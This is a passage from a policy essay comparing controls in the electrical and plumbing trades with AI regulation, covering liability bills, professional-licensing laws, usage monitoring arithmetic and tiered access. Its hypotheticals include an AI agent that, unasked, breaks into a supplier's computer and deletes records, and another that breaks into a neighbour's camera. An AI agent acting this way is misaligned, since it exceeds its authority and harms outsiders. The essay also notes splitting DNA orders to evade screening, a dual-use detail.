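Other places are considering independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI systems under government supervision. Fathom (2026), an advocacy group that promotes these organisations and sponsored California's bill, welcomed Virginia's decision to study them and supported Connecticut's pilot. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a similar proposal in Congress.

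| Place | Status | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Law signed in July 2026 | Compulsory audits of large developers |
| California | Two laws signed in September 2026 | A register of AI auditors, and steps towards choosing and regulating verification organisations by 2028 |
| Virginia | Law signed in April 2026 | A study |
| Connecticut | Passed by the legislature | A voluntary pilot |
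| US Congress | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Federally licensed verification of the most powerful models |

Earlier versions of California's bill offered developers much more, including two protections that the final law omits. The version analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) would have given certified developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by their models. Another version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise.

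Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. But it would also have protected them from claims over hazards that the certifier missed. Certifiers do miss hazards: flexible gas pipe passed its tests before anyone realised that lightning could damage it. Lawmakers were right to drop the idea because methods for testing AI are still immature.

### AI that poses as a professional or replaces one

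Some laws restrict how companies may present AI, and others restrict the work it may do. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, mainly restricts presentation. It bars companies from using titles or wording that falsely suggest a licensed health professional is providing an AI system's advice. A company can break this law even if the advice is good, but a chatbot clearly identified as software may discuss symptoms. In 2026 Tennessee passed a similar ban on presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional.

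Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that regulates the work itself. Nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so its reach depends heavily on where general conversation ends and therapy begins.

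Restricting advice also raises questions about free speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the US Supreme Court sided with a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, and treated the counsellor's conversations with clients as protected speech. That case concerned a human professional and a law that favoured one viewpoint, so it doesn't decide whether Illinois may keep AI out of therapy. Laws against falsely claiming a licence are probably safer, because the US Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising.

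In March 2026 an American insurer owned by Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a test case for the legal profession. The insurer alleged that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a claim she had already settled.

### Does any of this apply to wiring advice?

OpenAI's rules are broader than these state laws because they aren't limited to one profession. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to build or offer AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid customers to suggest that the AI holds professional credentials.

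The previous version prohibited giving this kind of advice, such as legal or medical advice, without a professional's involvement. Users could still ask ChatGPT for it, as the law firm Baker Donelson explained in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. The new wording makes it clearer that the rule is for people who build tools for others. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the earlier terms as a way to shift liability to users. It cites a lawyer, Brenda Leong, who said people should understand that the machine is not their lawyer.

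OpenAI's policy names no building trade, and it probably doesn't cover ordinary advice on wiring, gas or plumbing. Licences in these trades generally control who may do the work, not who may explain it. Queensland's law barred the Bunnings customer from replacing the plug, but bookshops and video sites that explain how to do it don't need an electrician's licence, and by the same reasoning neither does the chatbot. British gas law likewise defines gas work as physical tasks such as installing, repairing and disconnecting. Design is the main exception, because many American states require a licensed engineer for the electrical plans of larger buildings. A tool that produced such plans without one could break both state law and OpenAI's policy.

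The Illinois and California laws don't cover electrical, gas or plumbing work either. Ordinary consumer law against deception would probably apply if a chatbot claimed to be a registered gas engineer, but a chatbot that makes no such claim can explain how to connect a cooker.

This gap is reasonable for most home repairs, since banning the advice would also ban useful warnings. A better rule would require companies that sell home-repair chatbots to make the chatbots ask where the user lives and say when the job needs a licence. Under this rule, the Bunnings chatbot would have told its Queensland customer to call an electrician.

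### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Several of the directive's rules suit AI. A maker remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect once the injured person shows that one is likely. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and lost data. It excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business, but a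 company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product.

It is less clear whether wrong advice from a chatbot counts as a defect. The directive's introduction says that information is not a product. A 2021 case under the old directive concerned an Austrian newspaper that had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the paper it was printed on.

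An AI company could make the same argument about instructions for wiring a socket. But a newspaper prints the same column for everyone, whereas a chatbot is software designed to answer each person's question. If its instructions regularly put the earth wire on the wrong terminal, it is reasonable to call the software defective. The Court of Justice has not yet decided this question.

### American cases on bad advice

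In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable after two people relied on its mushroom encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that guides someone through a repair step by step resembles a chart in some ways and a book in others.

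The leading chatbot cases involve emotional harm rather than faulty instructions. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. Character Technologies and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, made similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that their son had broken its terms of use.

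The business that offers a chatbot can also be liable. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to treat the chatbot as responsible for its own statements. On the same reasoning, a hardware shop might be liable for careless advice from its chatbot, even if another company made the model.

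Several people may share the fault for an accident that follows honest advice. An amateur who ignores a clear warning to turn off the power should bear more of the loss than one who follows every step correctly.

### Help given to a criminal

American courts often don't hold a defendant liable for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime, unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it. This rule could protect an AI developer when someone uses its system to commit a crime.

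*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows how far a publisher's liability can extend. A contract killer had used Paladin's manual on murder to kill three people. The court allowed the victims' families to sue, but Paladin had conceded for the sake of argument that it intended criminals to use the book. AI developers forbid such uses and try to block them, so a victim would have a harder case against them. The victim's strongest claim would be that the developer knew of a serious danger and left out a safeguard that its competitors used.

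Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst crimes because no developer could pay for an epidemic that kills millions. Liability for backflow into a city's water supply has the same weakness.

### An agent's own act

An AI agent can harm someone without giving anyone advice. Suppose a householder asks an agent to find a cheap replacement for a discontinued valve. Without being asked to, the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to check its stock, and it deletes the order records. The supplier is harmed even though it never agreed to deal with the agent.

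California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The supplier would still have to establish the rest of its case, including who was at fault.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would assign more of that responsibility to the developer. As Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The supplier could then claim against the developer instead of having to show that a householder gave careless instructions. Much would depend on how a final law defined "unintended", since an agent may do something its user half expected.

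Other bills divide responsibility differently. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers when licensed professionals use their AI to serve clients, provided the developers publish certain technical information. The rationale is that a doctor or lawyer can judge the output, so it doesn't extend to amateurs, who often can't.

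### Should developers pay?

The main argument for developer liability is that developers can prevent many accidents at once. One change to a model can correct a dangerous wiring instruction for every user, whereas each amateur would have to discover the mistake separately. Developers also know more than users about how often a model fails. If developers don't pay for the harm, they have less reason to spend money on reducing it, and people who never used the AI may bear the loss.

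The main argument against it is that models would refuse useful help. A developer that had to pay for all the harm from an answer would want to give it only if

revenue from the answer > chance of harm × size of the loss

Society gains from an answer if its benefit to the user exceeds the expected loss. Suppose advice on replacing a socket is worth an average of $5 to the householder and earns the developer one cent. One answer in 100,000 leads to a fire that does $50,000 of damage, so the expected loss is 50 cents. Society gains from the answer, but a developer liable for the damage loses an average of 49 cents by giving it and would prefer to tell everyone to call an electrician.

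The developer could charge more, and a householder who gains $5 should be willing to pay an extra 50 cents. But charging is difficult for a free chatbot, especially if users can switch to an open-weight model whose maker is abroad or has no money to pay claims. The developer could also make its answers safer, which is what liability is supposed to encourage. If better warnings cut the chance of a fire by 90%, the expected loss would fall to five cents.

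Lawsuits can drive companies out of a market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a childhood vaccine in the United States raised its price and led several manufacturers to stop making it. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A levy on AI subscriptions could fund similar compensation for common accidents, but it would give each developer little reason to be careful unless careless companies paid more.

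The case for strict liability is strongest when an agent harms an outsider. The victim had no chance to refuse the risk, and the developer has much more control over an agent's behaviour than over an amateur's work. A negligence rule is better for advice, because a developer that tests its model and gives sensible warnings could still let it answer questions about sockets without paying for every fire that results.

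## Which of the trades' controls would work for AI

Like the trades' other controls, making developers pay suits some AI harms better than others. Each control depended on a condition that AI may not meet.

| Control point | What made it work in the trades | Does AI meet that condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A limited use that a laboratory can test | Narrow tools do, general-purpose models don't |
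| Person | A user who wants to be safe | Most users do, but a few want to cause harm |
| Job | A result that someone can inspect | Often, if the work leaves an object or a full record |
| Supply | A connection that someone else controls | Hosted models and synthetic DNA do, downloaded models don't |
| Aftermath | A defendant whom victims can find and who can pay | For ordinary accidents, but not for catastrophes |

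Three imaginary amateurs illustrate this. A home wirer adds a kitchen socket by following a chatbot's instructions. A network tester asks an AI agent to look for security weaknesses in a home network. A DNA hobbyist uses a chatbot to design a gene that makes harmless bacteria glow, and orders the DNA.

### The product

UL can test a socket for its stated use, but tests could cover only a small part of what a general-purpose chatbot does. That gap matters less for people wiring their own homes, because a listed socket still resists heat and an RCD still cuts the current during a fault, even if the chatbot's instructions were bad.

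The network tester needs a limit on the agent itself. Britain caps plug-in solar kits at 800 watts, which protects even owners who never read the manual. The software around an agent can impose a similar limit. If that software blocks every connection except those to the tester's own devices and to the AI model, the agent can't break into a stranger's computer after misreading its task. A laboratory could test that block without predicting everything the agent might try.

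For the DNA hobbyist, the product most worth certifying is the seller's screening software. A laboratory can measure how often the software recognises sequences from known viruses and toxins, but measuring how often it would miss a dangerous sequence that nobody has seen before is much harder. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) describes the same difficulty with scanning private messages for images of child abuse. Testers can use a list of right answers to check software that matches known images, but no such list exists for new images.

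### The person

People who wire a socket in their own home are at risk themselves if they do it badly, so a clear warning from the chatbot may be enough to change what they do.

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) explains that Americans without a law licence may give general legal information but may not apply the law to someone's particular situation. A similar rule for home repair would let a chatbot describe a typical socket but not comment on a photograph of the user's wires. That would be a mistake, because amateurs most need help when their wiring isn't typical.

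The network tester can get help with routine security work from ordinary models. For riskier work, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed that developers block requests from most users, allow them from vetted users, and monitor what the vetted users do. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber works this way. According to OpenAI's help page, an individual must be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and log in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes government identification.

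Approved users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, but checking a user's passport doesn't show whether they own a router. An agent could get better evidence by first asking the user to change a setting on the router, which a neighbour normally couldn't do. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

Intent is hardest to check in biology. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing which biology requests AI models refuse, lists this difficulty as a problem for tiered access, along with approved researchers sharing their login details. It would allow restrictions on help with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, even for verified researchers. That seems right, but it doesn't help the DNA hobbyist, who can prove who they are much more easily than they can prove that their purpose is harmless.

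### The job

An inspector can check the connections in a socket wherever the owner learned to make them. AI mainly affects how much work there is to inspect. English householders already had little reason to report their work when reporting cost them £251, compared with £3.50 for a registered installer. If chatbots encourage more people to do their own wiring, inspectors will miss more of it unless reporting becomes cheaper. A chatbot could tell the owner to photograph the cables before closing the wall. That would help anyone who inspects the work later, although a photograph can't show whether a screw is tight.

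The network tester's agent can leave a more complete record than an electrician does, because its software can log every command it runs and every device it contacts. But the agent can do damage long before anyone reads the log, so the software should require the owner's approval before a risky step, such as an attack that might crash a device. For a similar reason, inspectors in Portland look at cables before the owner covers them.

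Screening DNA orders already works much like requiring a permit for each job. But a reviewer reading a chatbot conversation would know much less than a DNA seller, because the user may later do something quite different from what they discussed.

### The supply

Restricting supply can't control people who do their own electrical work. Their homes already have power, and if a chatbot refuses to help, they can find the same instructions in a video.

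The network tester depends on a hosted model, and the model's developer can suspend the account. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also identifies cloud computing companies as a control point, but finds that they verify customers inconsistently. If the tester runs an open-weight model on a home computer, neither the developer nor a cloud company can stop the work.

Hobbyists can't download DNA, so sellers are in a much stronger position to control who gets it. A malicious buyer can still split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them separately. The same review recommends that sellers look for patterns across orders. To catch someone who uses several sellers, competing companies would have to share some customer information, so lawmakers would need to decide who holds it and for how long. The extra work seems justified for DNA because few people order it and the worst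 outcome is an epidemic.

### The aftermath

If a new socket wired by a homeowner starts a fire, the homeowner's insurer can pay for the damage next door. A saved chatbot conversation could also show whether the chatbot gave a wrong instruction or the homeowner ignored a correct one.

Suppose instead that the network tester's agent breaks into a neighbour's security camera. The developer of a hosted model probably has records of what happened and enough money to pay a claim. If the model is open-weight, the neighbour may have only the tester to sue.

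Advice from an unlicensed source can also leave a gap in liability. In the United States, someone who relies on bad legal advice from a nonlawyer generally can't sue for malpractice, because the nonlawyer never owed them a lawyer's duty of care. Chatbot developers may benefit from the same gap in other professions.

Liability is least useful for the DNA order, since nobody could pay for the damage an epidemic would cause. The seller's check before shipping therefore matters much more than any lawsuit afterwards.

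### What happens if a company checks everyone

A company might try to inspect every use of its AI, as cities try to inspect every new circuit. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Suppose that one in a million is malicious, and that an automatic filter catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. In one week the results would be

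Malicious users = 1,200,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,200

Malicious users caught = 1,200 × 0.99 = 1,188

Innocent users flagged = 1,199,998,800 × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000

The filter would miss only 12 malicious users, but it would flag about 1,010 innocent users for each malicious one it caught. Spending ten minutes reviewing each flagged user would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff.

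Europe's debate about scanning private messages involves the same arithmetic. bidt's *Chat control decoded* calculates that a filter that wrongly flagged just 0.001% of the ten billion messages sent in the EU each day would make about 100,000 mistakes a day. Mistakes also use up investigators' time. In 2024, according to Wilde, specialist prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open around 2,300 investigations into people whose hijacked social media accounts had posted abuse material, because those people had done nothing wrong. A prosecutor still had to read each report first.

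AI companies already make decisions about their users on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These bans cover every kind of rule-breaking, including use from unsupported countries, so the total doesn't measure how many users were dangerous. About 398,000 users appealed and 42,000 of them (11%) won, up from about 3% in the previous period. Most banned users never appealed, so the overall error rate is unknown, but tens of thousands of users were wrongly banned in six months, so an appeal process is essential.

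Job-by-job permits would therefore be a bad way to control ordinary AI use. A human reviewer would delay millions of harmless questions to find very few dangerous ones, and many users would switch to a model that didn't require a permit. Permits make more sense for a few actions with serious consequences, such as shipping a synthetic gene or attacking someone else's computer system.

Checking everyone automatically is more acceptable if a false alarm only means an answer from a weaker model, as it normally does with Anthropic's Fable models. False alarms can still be confusing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the filters also check files and search results, so something the user didn't write may trigger them.

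### Would checking only risky fields help?

Limiting checks to a few fields removes most users from the calculation. Suppose that 1% of users, or 12 million people, ask about advanced biology or hacking, and that all 1,200 malicious users are among them. The table is based on the filter still catching 1,188 of the malicious users.

| Users checked | Innocent users wrongly flagged | Number flagged | Innocent people flagged for each malicious user caught |
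|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.2 billion | 0.1% | 1.2 million | 1,010 |
| 12 million in risky fields | 0.1% | 12,000 | 10 |
| 12 million in risky fields | 10% | 1.2 million | 1,010 |

The last row matters because filters probably make more mistakes in these fields, where good and bad requests look alike. Anthropic uses the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to explain why medical research is hard to separate from work on a poison. To develop the drug, scientists isolated parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested safeguards for biology assistants and could not rule out that the safeguards burdened 41% of comparable harmless requests in one test and 52% in another.

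Narrow checks are still better, mainly because they make it practical to gather other evidence. A company can't investigate 1.2 billion people, but it can ask the much smaller number who want its models' full hacking or biology abilities to show who they are and what they are working on. Everyone else in those fields can use a weaker model without applying.

Even a correct flag doesn't always prevent harm. In June 2025 OpenAI's automatic system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", according to OpenAI's letter to a Canadian minister. Eight months later the attacker killed five children and a teacher, DW reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. A lower threshold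 for reporting users might have helped here, but the police would also receive many more reports about people who would never hurt anyone.

### Can rules made for careless people stop malicious ones?

Codes and permits mostly assume that people want safe houses, so they would work badly against an attacker, who will lie on an application.

Some of the trades' controls work even when people are dishonest. The maker of the best connector for aluminium wiring supplies the necessary tool only to electricians it has trained, and a water company can disconnect a building that lacks protection against backflow. DNA sellers and developers of hosted models can similarly refuse or cut off customers. Lawmakers should therefore rely on these suppliers to stop malicious users, and reserve warnings and simple reporting for honest mistakes.

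A ban achieves less without a way to check that people obey it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying that countries comply with its ban, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls designing one the central unsolved problem.

### Can slow rules govern fast models?

The American electrical code gets a new edition every three years, while Anthropic substantially changed Fable 5's biology filter within about two months of releasing the model. A law that specified how such a filter must work would soon be out of date and might prevent improvements.

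Duties and tests are best set out in separate documents. A law can require a developer to test for dangerous abilities, give outsiders access and report serious accidents. A technical body can then revise the tests as often as necessary. UL does something similar when it publishes an outline of investigation before a full standard is ready. Each certificate should cover only one version of a model, as UL's AI certificates do.

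This gives technical experts a lot of power, and many of them work for the companies they would regulate. The body should publish its reasons for each change and include experts who don't work for developers.

### Licensing the engineers

Some writers would license the people who build AI instead of its users. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) proposes that AI engineers should need accredited training and a licence, follow professional standards, and face malpractice claims if they breach them. Engineers could then refuse a manager's unsafe order by pointing out that obeying it would put their licence at risk. Sharma also expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which could compensate victims.

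Schneier on Security's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) notes that the idea of licensing software engineers is decades old. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) found that such proposals had made little progress. Professional bodies in computing could expel members, but those people could keep working because the job didn't require a licence.

Critics object that licensing would protect established companies. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) calls licences for AI impractical and anti-competitive, and notes that Altman was among those asking for them. It prefers enforceable standards and a dedicated regulator. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* warns that companies could also gain control of a new regulator. A similar problem arose with electricity in the 1880s, when Thomas Edison used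 deaths from high-voltage wires to argue for banning the alternating current his competitors sold.

Sharma replies that licensing individuals would make the market more open, because licensed engineers could leave a large company and use their credentials to attract investors. That is a fair point about engineers, but a start-up would still need the money and computing power to train a model. A better safeguard is to license as little as possible. Governments could require approval only for a few dangerous abilities, let any competent laboratory do the tests, and give rejected applicants an independent appeal.

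The evidence from the trades also gives little reason to expect much from licensing AI engineers. Kleiner and Park found that stricter licensing of electricians and plumbers had little measurable effect on deaths. An electrician can test a whole circuit, whereas no single engineer can check everything a large model might do. Licensing engineers would also not affect an amateur who modifies a downloaded model at home.

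CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* describes a more practical proposal to make organisations responsible for the professional advice their AI gives. They would have to test its accuracy, disclose its limits, keep records and pay for foreseeable harm. A hardware chain with a home-repair chatbot could meet those duties without anyone having to decide whether software can hold an electrician's licence.

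### How far does the comparison with electricity go?

General-purpose AI, like electricity, has no single intended use. Electrical codes deal with this by setting stricter rules for a bathroom than for a bedroom, and AI rules can likewise be stricter for a DNA order than for a recipe. According to the R Street Institute, the United States has never had one regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics, and has mostly relied on general law and rules for particular uses. Rules for particular uses won't cover a dangerous use that nobody has thought of, so developers still need to test new models for unexpected abilities.

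Electricity became safe partly because people took the danger seriously. Overhead wires killed people in New York, and the city made companies bury them. *The AI panic looks a lot like early criticism of electricity* (Jones, 2024) draws a different lesson from this history, suggesting that fears of AI may look exaggerated in hindsight.

Other comparisons focus on companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for early transparency by citing the history of tobacco and oil companies that misrepresented their data, but cautions that AI companies may not have the same motives. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) looks at commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models dominate for catastrophic risks, including proposals for an international agency like the one that inspects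 nuclear sites.

History can inform rules for AI, but it doesn't provide a design to copy. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology, because the technology itself didn't determine it. The trades had to negotiate such lines too. England began requiring householders to report new kitchen sockets in 2005 and dropped the requirement in 2013, although the wiring was just as dangerous as before.

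*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) objects more broadly that policies fail when they treat AI as a tool, because AI systems shape society in ways that no single person fully controls. This is less convincing for the home wirer, who uses a chatbot much like a manual and makes every connection by hand. But the network tester's agent chooses its own steps and may take one that neither the user nor the developer expected. Wiring codes never had to cover equipment that could make its own connections, so they offer little guidance on when an agent should stop and ask.
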